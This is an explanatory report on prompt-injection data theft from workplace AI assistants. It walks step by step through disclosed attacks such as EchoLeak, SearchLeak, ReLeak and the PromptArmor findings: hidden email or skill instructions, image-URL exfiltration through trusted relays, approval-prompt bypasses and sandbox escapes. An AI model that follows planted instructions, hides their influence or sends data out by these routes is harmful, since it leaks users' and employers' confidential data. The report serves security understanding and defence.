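# Prompt-injection data theft from AI productivity tools in enterprises, healthcare and government contracting

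## What are AI productivity tools, and what is prompt injection?

AI productivity tools are programs that use a large language model, a system trained to predict and generate text, to read, write or act on an employee's email, files, calendar or business records. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that the model will process, and the model follows them as though they came from the user or the developer. Attackers can use this to distort a summary or disrupt a service, but employers worry most about exfiltration, the movement of data out of an organisation to someone not entitled to it. In August 2026 OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications for the third year running. The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement; on recorded incidents alone, prompt injection would not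 have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

AI productivity tools come in several kinds. Office suite assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot work across the word processor, the mailbox and the calendar. Some email clients have a built-in model that summarises threads and drafts replies. Note and document tools such as Google's NotebookLM answer questions about a collection of files, and Slack AI does much the same for a company's chat messages. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending a message, as well as producing text. Desktop agents operate the employee's own computer. For example, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome clicks through web pages, and OpenAI's Codex writes and runs code. Customer-record agents work in the databases where sales and support staff keep accounts,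 enquiries and deals.

Connectors, which let an AI tool read from or act in another service, blur these categories. Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365* listed Salesforce, company databases and local file shares among the sources that an organisation could add to Copilot's search, so an office assistant may read customer records too.

The harm from a theft depends on what data the tool can access. At a hospital, it may have access to protected health information (PHI), identifiable health data covered by the US health-privacy law HIPAA. At a government contractor, it may have access to controlled unclassified information (CUI), unclassified US government information that rules require its holders to protect.

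### What happens when an employee asks a question

Suppose an employee types "summarise my recent mail". The model has no direct access to the mailbox, so the software around it has to fetch the messages. In Copilot, according to Microsoft, the software searches the emails, chats and documents that the employee has permission to open. It adds what it finds to the request, a step Microsoft calls grounding, and sends the combined text to the model. The model generates a summary, and the software displays it.

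A model's context window is the text it can take in for a single response. In the mail example, it holds, in order, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request, and the messages.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent runs a model in a loop. The model can output a tool call instead of a final answer. The software then runs the tool, adds the result to the context and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. If an employee asks for replies as well as a summary, that single request might lead the agent to search the mailbox, read an attachment, query the customer database and send a message.

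Microsoft stresses that Copilot can open only what the employee could already open. This stops one employee from using the assistant to read another's files, but it does not restrict who wrote the text that Copilot reads. Anyone can email an employee, and if a recent message comes from an attacker, it enters the same context window as messages from colleagues, and the assistant processes it with the employee's full access. Microsoft lists emails, files, chats, meetings, sales accounts and opportunities among Copilot's sources, and Copilot's use of work data is on by default for staff with the add-on licence.

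### Why a model has no enforced boundary between instructions and data

Ordinary software once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, which programmers found a way to prevent. Suppose a web form asks for a customer's name and a careless program pastes the answer into a command written in SQL, the language of many databases. An attacker can enter part of a command instead of a name, and the database will run it. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the customer's entry separately, so the database engine never interprets the entry as a command.

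Language models have no equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model only predicts the "next token", a word or piece of a word. It receives the system prompt, the employee's request and the stranger's email as one sequence. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older class of flaw in which a privileged program performs an action for someone who lacks the privileges to do it.

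Developers label each stretch of text that current models receive as the system prompt, the user's request, the model's own earlier output or the result of a tool, and they train models to give these different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much these labels affect the way a model internally represents text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because only the labels differed, the classifier could learn only their effect. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, processed by a small open model, gpt-oss-20b. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85 percent as reasoning under the correct labels, and still scored 85 percent when the researchers labelled the whole conversation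 as the user's words.

Style had outweighed the label, and other models showed the same pattern with text that sounds like a user's request but arrives under the tool label, as a hostile email would. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2 percent where this confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest. The labels do have some effect, and recent models ignore many crude injections. But models follow the labels through a learned tendency that suitable wording can override, whereas a database engine applies its rule every time.

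The missing boundary also causes trouble within the data. An email program keeps the sender's address and the body of a message in separate fields, and the sender can freely control only the body. Choi and colleagues showed that text in the body can imitate the punctuation that separates one message from the next, so that the model responds as if there were a second email from a trusted colleague. A conventional program would reject the imitation unless it matched the format exactly, but the model accepted rough approximations. This attack needs no false instruction, because the agent carries out the employee's own request using forged facts.

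### Direct injection, indirect injection and flaws in code

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the system, such as a customer who types instructions into a company's chatbot to make it reveal its system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that the AI will read later, and someone else triggers them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes this distinction and notes that the victim of an indirect attack is often the user. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a model to score CVs. A candidate who never uses that software hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

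Data theft from workplace assistants mostly happens through indirect injection, since the employee who owns the data has no reason to attack the tool. This theft also differs from jailbreaking, in which someone persuades a model to produce material that its developer trained it to refuse. An assistant isn't trained to refuse requests to forward email, because forwarding email is one of its normal functions.

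Prompt injection is also distinct from a flaw in program code. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) excludes attacks such as buffer overflows, where a programming error lets an attacker corrupt a computer's memory, because they do not work through the model, even when the result is similar. A programmer can find and correct such an error, but prompt injection does not depend on one. The search returns the right messages, the permission checks hold, and the model processes the text it receives.

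Actual thefts can involve both. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes one example, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. An email supplied the instructions, and gaps in Copilot's filtering of links and images let the data out. Microsoft could repair the gaps, but such a repair closes one route for data to leave and leaves the model as open to injected instructions as before.

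### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) lists three conditions for data theft: the tool has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Theft requires all three at once, so removing any one prevents the theft, though it does not prevent the injection.

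A research assistant that browses the web but has no access to the company's mail or files may still open a hostile page and follow the instructions there. However, the only non-public information it could leak is the employee's question.

An assistant that searches only policies written by the company's own staff, with incoming mail and web search switched off, may have access to a good deal of confidential material, but outsiders have nowhere to put instructions that it would read. This protection lasts until someone saves a document from outside the company in the folder the assistant searches.

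The last case is a mail summariser that can only show plain text on the employee's screen. It cannot send messages, display links or load pictures from other servers. A hostile email may ruin the summary or fill it with falsehoods, but it cannot make the tool send the mailbox's contents to an attacker.

This third condition is harder to remove than it looks. A web address can have data written into it, so an attacker's server receives that data when a browser opens a link to the server or loads an image from it. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, or even offer the user a link to click, as a possible exit for data. Connectors to other services add more exits. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for these connectors, encourages users to combine connectors from different suppliers, and a vendor cannot vouch for combinations it did not design. A single connector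 can also meet all three conditions, as GitHub's official one did when it could read public comments that anyone could have written, open private code and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

An email assistant meets two of the conditions just by summarising mail, because a mailbox contains both private data and untrusted content. Its safety then depends heavily on restricting how it can send data out.

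### Origins

Jon Cefalu reported the first known prompt injection vulnerability to OpenAI on May 3, 2022, according to ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*. The problem became widely known that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was asked to translate text but followed a command in it instead. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection. He hoped for a similar fix, in which developers would pass instructions and data separately, but one OpenAI model already accepted them separately and was still vulnerable. By April 2023, Willison judged such a fix "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the existing architecture.

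The early examples were mostly direct attacks, and they usually caused embarrassment. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and tried it on real products. They found that invisible text on a web page could steer the Bing Chat assistant in the sidebar of Microsoft's browser. They also anticipated that an email containing instructions could make an assistant look up personal data and send it out, and that such emails could spread from one mailbox to the next. The email attacks were still largely a forecast, because assistants that could read and send email were only starting to appear.

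In August 2024, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* showed that an attacker with an account in a company's Slack workspace could obtain text from private channels they could not open. The attacker posted instructions in a public channel with no other members. When a colleague asked Slack AI for a password-like key stored in a private channel, the search put both the key and the attacker's instructions into the same context window, and the answer included a link with the key in its address. Clicking the link sent the key to the attacker's server. The answer cited only the colleague's private channel, which made the attack hard to trace.

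Slack at first judged the evidence insufficient and replied that search across public channels was intended behaviour. This was accurate about the search but did not address what the model did with the results. Salesforce, Slack's owner, then deployed a patch and told Candid.Technology that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Slack AI had also begun to draw on uploaded files on the day of PromptArmor's first report. PromptArmor had not tested an attack through these files, but warned that an attacker might no longer need an account, since an employee could download a PDF without noticing its hidden instructions and upload it to Slack.

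## How does one email take data out of a workplace assistant?

An assistant that reads email already meets two of Willison's three conditions, so a thief needs only a way to get the data out, and a chat window that displays pictures can provide one. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, demonstrated this in January 2025 with EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. One email from an outsider could make Copilot send internal data to the attacker's server. The attack was "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link, but only had to use Copilot as usual. The flaw is publicly listed as CVE-2025-32711.

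In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) pieced the attack together from published reports and did not reproduce it, so some of their account of Microsoft's filters is inference. However, they identify which safeguard failed at each stage.

### The email arrives and Copilot retrieves it

Only the organisation's staff can use its Copilot, and the attacker has no account or accomplice there. The attacker can only email an employee who uses Copilot from time to time.

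Ordinary mail security looks mainly for spam and malicious attachments. The EchoLeak email was plain text, so Reddy and Gujral assume that it would reach the mailbox. Microsoft also had a classifier that scans text for attempts at prompt injection and blocks them. A direct order to the assistant to ignore its instructions would have triggered the classifier, but Aim Labs wrote the email as a normal business request to the recipient, and the classifier let it through. Much genuine office mail also consists of requests to find, compile or send something, so a disguised instruction is hard to distinguish from it.

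The email has no effect until the employee asks Copilot a question, so the attacker cannot choose when the attack happens. Copilot's search must also return the email. That condition is easily met if the employee asks for a summary of recent mail, since any recent message qualifies.

Copilot's permission check does not help at this stage because it ignores who wrote a message. Reddy and Gujral argue that a rule against using mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects would have defeated EchoLeak, because the instructions would not have reached the model. The drawback of such a rule is that the answer to a question about a project is sometimes in a customer's email.

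### The model follows the email and gathers the data

The attacker's email is now in the context window alongside internal material. Once the classifier has missed it, the main protection left is the model's learned tendency to give retrieved text less authority than the employee's request. In EchoLeak, this protection failed too. Aim Labs called the result an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation had caused the model to use data from inside it.

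The email told Copilot to pick out the most sensitive details in its context. The attacker therefore did not need to know what the company was working on, whereas someone who breaks into a file server has to find out what is there and decide what is worth taking. The permission check only limited the theft to material that the employee could open.

The email also instructed Copilot not to mention it, so the answer gave the employee no hint that an outside message had influenced it. The only visible trace might be what looked like a broken image.

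### How a request for an image can carry text

Copilot could not send email on its own at the time, so Aim Labs needed another exit. It used the way browsers load pictures.

When a page includes a picture from another server, the browser has to request the picture, and the request contains the picture's full address. Suppose that Copilot's answer includes a picture with this made-up address:

`pictures.example/dot.png?note=our-bid-is-4.2-million`

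The part of the address before the slash identifies the server. Web developers normally use the part after the question mark for small details, such as the size of picture they want. The browser sends the whole address without checking what that part means, so the server at pictures.example receives "our-bid-is-4.2-million" with the request. Web servers commonly log such requests, so whoever runs this one can read the bid in the log. This works even if the server has no picture, because the data arrives before the server replies.

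An ordinary link can carry text in the same way, but the browser requests a link's address only when someone clicks it, while it requests a picture as soon as the answer appears.

### How EchoLeak got past the exit controls

Microsoft had foreseen both routes. Copilot's software removed links to outside sites from an answer before the employee saw it. Language models usually format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation in which a link's address can appear right beside the linked words or be listed separately, like a footnote. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's filter caught only the first form. That gap alone would have let an attacker steal data if the employee clicked a link. Markdown also allows a picture's address to be written in the footnote style, which removed the need for the click.

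The remaining barrier was Copilot's content security policy, a list of the servers from which the browser may load material for a web page. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser blocked the request for the picture.

Aim Labs got around this with a Microsoft Teams service that was on the list. The service generates previews by fetching whatever web address it receives. The researchers put the attacker's address, with the stolen text in it, inside an address for the Teams service. The browser checked the outer address and found it on the list. The Teams server then requested the inner address, which sent the text to the attacker. Security engineers call it server-side request forgery when an outsider gets a trusted server to make a request for them. The browser applied its rule correctly, but the list included a server that would forward requests anywhere.

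EchoLeak was new in that an outsider could start the attack by email, with no click needed. Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft from a product in use, but this overstates its novelty. PromptArmor had extracted a key from Slack AI the year before, and Willison saw EchoLeak as an extended version of a leak already found in a dozen products. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on June 11. Microsoft told customers that they had nothing to install. It also told them that it had found no evidence of real attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

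### SearchLeak: one click, and a different Microsoft relay

A year later, on June 15, 2026, the security company Varonis published SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), an attack on the search feature in the enterprise version of Copilot. The attack starts with a link, which an attacker could easily send by email, instead of text hidden in an email. According to Varonis's account, published through the Cloud Security Alliance, the web address for a Copilot search can include the search text, and Copilot treated that text as a request to carry out. An attacker could therefore write instructions into a link, and when an employee clicked it, Copilot received them as though the employee had typed them.

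A rule that keeps outside mail away from internal documents might have worked against EchoLeak, but it doesn't help here, because the instructions arrive in the place meant for the employee's own words. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) warned that filters for suspicious links might also struggle to detect this link, because it led to a genuine Microsoft site. The notice listed emails, files in Microsoft's SharePoint and OneDrive storage, and one-time login codes among the data at risk. Login codes expire quickly, but an attacker who obtains one in time may be able to get into another account.

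A sanitiser should have made the image harmless by converting any web code in Copilot's answer into text that the browser displays without acting on it. But Copilot shows an answer while the model is still generating it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46401* explains that the image's code was live on the page just long enough for the browser to request the picture before the sanitiser converted it. The content security policy then failed as it had in EchoLeak, except that the permitted server belonged to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search fetches a picture from an address that the user supplies, and it forwarded the stolen text as Teams had.

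The flaw's severity ratings differ. Microsoft labelled it "critical", according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026). Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft scored it only 6.5 on CVSS, the industry's ten-point severity scale, because the victim has to do something. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 on the basis that the victim does not. Varonis's attack does need a click, so the lower score describes it more accurately, though a busy employee could easily click a link to a real Microsoft address. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time the details came out.

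### ReLeak: three exits without a click

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team behind EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. On December 3, 2026, the team published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which presented three zero-click attack chains against Copilot. Like EchoLeak, each began with an email that the employee never needed to open and an ordinary question that caused Copilot to retrieve it. Microsoft's injection protection blocked none of them. According to Punto Informatico's coverage of *ReLeak*, Copilot did not obey direct orders in an email but could still follow instructions that resembled legitimate requests.

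The chains differed in how the data left. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, and Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, give these details:

| Exit | CVE number | CVSS score | Date of Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image that Bing fetched | CVE-2026-124115 | No confirmed public score | November 15, 2026 |
| A link in a file that Copilot saved | CVE-2026-124132 | No confirmed public score | November 11, 2026 |
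| Code that Copilot ran in its sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 8.6, up from an initial 7.4 | September 17, 2026 |

The Bing image worked much like the last part of SearchLeak. Copilot put confidential text into an image address, the browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing's servers passed the text on. This time an email supplied the instructions, so the employee did not have to click on anything.

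Data could also leave through a saved file instead of the chat window. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and store them in OneDrive or SharePoint. The attacker's email caused it to write a document containing a link with confidential text in the address. Microsoft's servers requested that address when they processed the new file in the background. In Cato's tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. A content security policy has no effect here because it governs what a browser loads, and no browser was involved. The employer's own network monitoring would probably have missed the theft too, since the request went from Microsoft's servers to the attacker's.

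The code route was the most direct. For calculations and charts, Copilot writes a short Python program and runs it in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate the program. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic enters or leaves this sandbox. Cato's researchers broke the isolation, and a program run by Copilot sent confidential data straight to an outside server, without a picture, link or relay. Microsoft rated this flaw critical. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same code feature, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

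Other researchers had broken out of Copilot's sandbox that summer. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) describes an attack (CVE-2026-32193, severity score 8.8) in which a malicious document opened a continuing two-way channel between the attacker and the victim's Copilot session. A ChatMate attacker could read each full answer and decide what to ask next, whereas EchoLeak's instructions were fixed once the email was sent.

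Microsoft made all three ReLeak repairs on its own servers and said customers did not need to act. Cato said it knew of no affected customers.

### Does every new capability add an exit?

Faisal concludes from ReLeak that as Copilot gained the ability to display images, write files and run code, each ability became a new way for data to leave. Antipov similarly reports that the assistant's newer agent features had increased the number of possible channels. This matters to buyers because vendors keep adding features, often to tools that the customer has already approved.

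Two of the ReLeak routes for taking data out, a file and a program, support the claim. In EchoLeak, data could leave only through what Copilot displayed on screen. By summer 2026, the same team could also get data out through these two routes, and Microsoft's controls on the chat window didn't apply to either.

The Bing image is an exception to the pattern because it relied on an old capability. Copilot already displayed images at the time of EchoLeak, and SearchLeak had used Bing as a relay before Cato reported its findings. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by mid-June, but a very similar route for taking data out was open again, or still open, when Cato's reports began about six weeks later, on July 29.

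Even the other two cases are less simple than the claim suggests. Writing a link into a document does not send data anywhere by itself, so the theft also required a background service that would follow the link. Reddy and Gujral's timeline shows that in January 2025 Aim Labs was already examining requests by SharePoint's servers as a possible way to get data out. Copilot's ability to write files gave attackers a new way to give such a service an address. The sandbox would not have added a way to get data out if its isolation had worked as documented.

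A new capability can also help an attacker without sending data to an outsider. Copilot's memory, for example, keeps information from one conversation to the next, so it can preserve an attacker's influence after the original conversation ends. In August 2026 Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that the attack combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's memory.

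The word "each" is also hard to justify from published research, because researchers tend to report the features that leaked data and leave out those they could not get to leak. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that when a feature lets the model pass an address or a program to something with network access, the vendor has to restrict outgoing traffic there too, because the chat window's restrictions don't cover it.

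### What the repeated patches show

Microsoft's repairs reached every customer without the customer having to do anything, but each repair seems to have been specific to one route. Reddy and Gujral write that after EchoLeak, Microsoft began to strip footnote-style links and embedded images from incoming external content, and reportedly gave organisations an option to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. Neither change stopped an image from carrying data out in SearchLeak, where the instructions came in through a link, or in ReLeak, where they came in by email again.

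The strongest evidence of a persistent weakness is that the same team got past Microsoft's injection protection in January 2025 and again in the summer of 2026, both times with an email that resembled a normal work request. Faisal quotes the team's verdict that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells security products for AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Microsoft's fixes confirm that the flaws existed.

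The number of patches is a poor measure of how insecure Copilot is. Microsoft disclosed three more critical Copilot flaws on May 7, 2026. Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026) links the disclosure to a Microsoft policy of being more open about flaws in its cloud services. Companies used to have less reason to publish such flaws, because customers have nothing to install. A longer list may therefore partly reflect better disclosure, and a vendor with no published flaws may have flaws it doesn't publish.

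It is also unclear from the patches how often an injected email succeeds. Cato's researchers used AI agents to generate test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt, but the reports do not give the number of refusals. If Copilot resisted far more attempts in 2026 than in 2025, the protection has improved even though it can still fail. The researchers' use of agents suggests that a determined attacker could automate much of the search for wording that works.

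Customers cannot inspect repairs on Microsoft's servers, so they cannot tell directly whether a fix made the model harder to mislead or only blocked one route for data to leave. The dates of the ReLeak fixes suggest that Microsoft blocked the routes separately. It repaired the sandbox on September 17, but data could still leave through the saved file until November 11 and through the Bing image until November 15. A change that reliably stopped Copilot from following the email's instructions would have closed all three routes on the same day.

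## Why did approval prompts and trusted-site lists fail?

Microsoft's list of permitted servers did not stop EchoLeak, SearchLeak or the Bing image in ReLeak, and other vendors' safeguards have failed in similar ways. Vendors of workplace agents commonly rely on approval prompts and allowlists. An approval prompt is an on-screen request for the user's permission before the tool acts. An allowlist names the destinations or actions that the system permits without further checks. In 2026 PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI vendors, published flaws in five products that had one or both of these safeguards. The attacks on all five were demonstrations by researchers.

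### Notion AI: an edit that took effect before approval

Notion is a workspace for company documents and databases, and Notion AI edits them on request. In PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, a user uploads a candidate's CV and asks for help updating a hiring tracker. Hidden text in the CV causes Notion AI to add an image to the tracker, and the image's web address contains the tracker's text. The user then sees a warning asking whether they trust the external site.

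Notion saved and displayed the edit without waiting for the user to answer the warning, and loading the image sent the text to the attacker. The data included salary expectations, feedback on candidates and diversity hiring goals. The question in the warning was sensible, and the address it displayed even contained the stolen text, but the user's answer could not prevent the theft.

Notion also had a model that scanned uploaded files for malicious content. PromptArmor did not try to bypass it, because the instructions could also have come from a web page or a Notion page, which Notion did not appear to scan. Notion fixed the problem with document edits on the night of January 7, 2026. PromptArmor had found a similar image problem in Notion Mail's drafting assistant, but the fix Notion confirmed was for document edits.

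Other developers have built tools that could act before the user approved. The editor version of Bob, IBM's coding agent, could fetch a file from an address in a proposed edit before the user accepted the edit. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows the prompt "Do you trust this folder?" when a developer opens a new project. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes three reported flaws in which an attacker's code could run before the developer had agreed. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings file at startup, and that file could contain a command to run. Claude Code now reads such files only after the developer accepts.

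Approval therefore has to come before any effect, including automatic saving and background loading. Previews make this difficult because users need to see an edit to judge it, but displaying an edit that contains an outside image is enough to send the data. A safe preview would have to show the image's address as plain text and load nothing.

### Copilot Cowork: messages that needed no approval

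Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft 365 agent that carries out longer tasks, such as clearing an inbox or preparing for a meeting. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asked permission before sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison (2026) discussed on May 26, found that Cowork sent messages without asking when the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this.

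The exception for messages to oneself was unsafe because opening one in Teams or Outlook could load an image from an outside server. Cowork could also obtain pre-authenticated download links, which let anyone with the link download a file without logging in. The agent gave the attacker access to whole files by writing these links into the image's address, whereas EchoLeak had been limited to the text that fits in an address.

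The instructions were in a skill, a file the agent follows to do a particular task. In the demonstration, the user found the skill online, uploaded it and asked Cowork to review the week's work. Cowork posted a recap to the user's own Teams account. The approval rule checked who would receive the message, but not what the message would do when opened. Cowork's activity log showed that it had sent a message but not what the message contained, even when the user clicked on the entry. Cowork can read almost anything the user can open in Microsoft 365, and the files in the test held financial and personal data.

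The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. The researchers first let Cowork choose automatically between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and then confirmed that the same text worked with Opus 4.7 alone. Opus, the more capable model, exposed more documents because it searched for them more thoroughly. Five trials are too few to give a precise success rate, because an attack that works 55 percent of the time would succeed in all five about one time in twenty. The agent also received the instructions in a skill, which it is supposed to follow, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would follow instructions in a stranger's email.

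Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* says users must explicitly approve "actions involving other people", such as sending emails. A message to oneself arguably falls outside that category. PromptArmor treated the problem as a risk of the product's design rather than a specific bug, and reported no fix. Microsoft made Cowork generally available three weeks later, on June 16, according to Collab365's *Copilot Cowork reaches GA with SharePoint permission stakes*.

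Administrators can block downloads from chosen SharePoint sites, which stops the agent from obtaining the links. Staff can then view those files only in a browser and cannot print them or open them in Word or Excel. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* states that Microsoft does not validate users' own skills and advises people to review the output carefully. That advice would not have helped here, because opening the output sent the links to the attacker.

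Scheduled tasks weaken approval further. Microsoft says Copilot may ask for the necessary approvals when the user sets up a recurring task, so that the task can run unattended later. The user therefore approves actions that the agent will base on emails and files that have not yet arrived.

### IBM Bob: one approved command covered others

Bob was in a closed test release when PromptArmor published *IBM AI ('Bob') Downloads and Executes Malware* in January 2026. The attack began when a user asked Bob to explain a code project from outside the company. The project's introductory notes contained instructions disguised as a security training exercise. Bob followed them and repeatedly asked for permission to run `echo`, a command that only prints text. After the third request, the user chose "always allow". Bob then ran, without asking again, a command that began with `echo` but also downloaded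 and ran a program from the attacker's server.

IBM designed Bob to split combined commands and request approval for each part, and to refuse commands nested inside other commands. But the splitting code did not detect one way of joining commands, and the nesting check did not detect one form of nesting, so the approval check recognised only `echo`. PromptArmor's managing director, Shankar Krishnan, said in TechNadu's *IBM Bob Prompt Injection Vulnerability* that the approval function "only ends up validating an allow-listed safe command". Even users who had not chosen "always allow" would have seen a request that named only `echo`.

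The attacker's program ran on the employee's computer, and PromptArmor warned that it could steal passwords, install spyware or take control of the machine.

IBM's documentation described automatic approval as "high risk" and advised users to list specific commands and avoid wildcards, which match many commands at once. The user in the demonstration had followed this advice by approving a single harmless command. Techzine's *IBM Bob aims to make vibe coding enterprise-ready* mentioned the flaws when Bob became generally available but did not report whether IBM had fixed them. Since August 2026, administrators have been able to turn off automatic approval on all the computers they manage, according to IBM's *August 2026 release 2* (2026).

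Copilot Cowork has a comparable shortcut. If a user chooses "Don't ask again", Cowork skips the prompt for "similar actions" in the same conversation. How safe this is depends on Cowork's criteria for similarity, which the user cannot see.

### Superhuman: a permitted Google address that anyone can use

Superhuman Mail, an email program with an AI assistant, had a content security policy that blocked images from unknown servers but allowed them from docs.google.com. That domain hosts both Google's online documents and its survey service, Google Forms. Anyone can create a form and write a URL that submits an entry to it when opened.

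In PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, a user asked for a summary of recent mail, and one unread message contained hidden instructions. These instructions caused the assistant to copy text from other emails into the address of the attacker's Google form and present that address as an image. The browser checked the address against the trusted-site list, which included Google, and requested the image. That request submitted the form. The user saw an answer without having to click anything, and the attacker read the emails in the form's responses.

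A single answer could contain the full text of several emails, and another contained parts of more than 40. PromptArmor's tests included financial, medical and legally privileged material.

Unlike EchoLeak, this attack did not need a trusted server to forward the request, because the attacker was an ordinary user of the trusted service and collected the data there. An employer watching its network would have seen only traffic to Google. The policy failed because it checked which company ran the server but did not check who could read the entry.

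The list also covered only one of the ways data could leave Superhuman. The assistant could search the web and open any address, including one that pointed to an attacker's server and contained email text. A related product, Superhuman Go, loaded images directly from an attacker's site. In a test of Go, a user asked for help with a page of customer reviews, and text planted on the page led the assistant to leak revenue and cost figures from the user's Gmail. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features and then repaired them, releasing the last patches on January 11, 2026.

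### Claude Cowork: the right company, the wrong account

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the employee's real one. The virtual machine could send data only to a short list of sites. The list included api.anthropic.com, the address software uses to reach Anthropic's models, because Cowork cannot function without it.

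That address also accepts file uploads from any Anthropic customer. Each upload includes an API key, a kind of password, and Anthropic stores the file in the account that the key belongs to. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, a user gave Cowork a folder of property records and uploaded a document disguised as a skill. Hidden text in the document supplied the attacker's key and told Claude to upload the largest file with it, so Anthropic stored the file in the attacker's account.

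Cowork did not ask for approval. The user could see the upload by expanding an entry labelled "Running command", but would have needed to understand the command to notice anything wrong. The stolen file contained loan figures and partial Social Security numbers, and the agent could also access everything else in the folder. PromptArmor ran this test with Claude Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 also uploaded customer records by the same route in a different scenario, where a developer had supplied a malicious guide.

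Security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported this exit in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* in October 2025, when it affected the code feature of Anthropic's ordinary chat product. He proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic's fix for Cowork is similar. A program inside the virtual machine now inspects requests to Anthropic's address and passes only those with the credential issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The check has to happen there because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

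Anthropic wrote of the flaw, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Its engineers had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. They now describe it as a "capability grant", meaning that allowing contact with a site also allows the use of every function the site offers.

By that standard, the rest of Cowork's list also needs examination. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* found that the new program inspects only traffic to Anthropic, and not connections to GitHub, PyPI and npm, where programmers share code. Rehberger had warned that other permitted sites might allow similar thefts, but he did not demonstrate one. In March 2026, Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* used the upload route outside Cowork, combining it with an injection through a link to take data from ordinary Claude.ai conversations. When Oasis published, Anthropic had fixed the injection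 and was still working on the other flaws.

### Can a more precise list solve the problem?

Lists of reputable sites are also weak because many of these sites redirect visitors to other addresses, so an agent that starts at a permitted site may end up somewhere else. OpenAI considers such lists insufficient for this reason, according to *How OpenAI Prevents URL-Based Data Exfiltration in ChatGPT AI Agents*.

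OpenAI instead checks the whole address. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, ChatGPT will open an address that OpenAI's web crawler has already encountered, but treats one that the model has newly composed as unsafe. An address that was public before the conversation began is unlikely to contain the user's data. Rehberger thinks this makes attacks more complex but does not solve the problem.

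This check would probably have stopped the Superhuman attack, because the assistant had to compose a new address for each theft. It would not have stopped the theft from Claude Cowork, where the upload address is always the same and the stolen file is sent separately. Preventing that theft requires checking whose account receives the data, because outsiders can also have accounts on a trusted domain, as they can on most of the file-sharing and messaging services that offices use.

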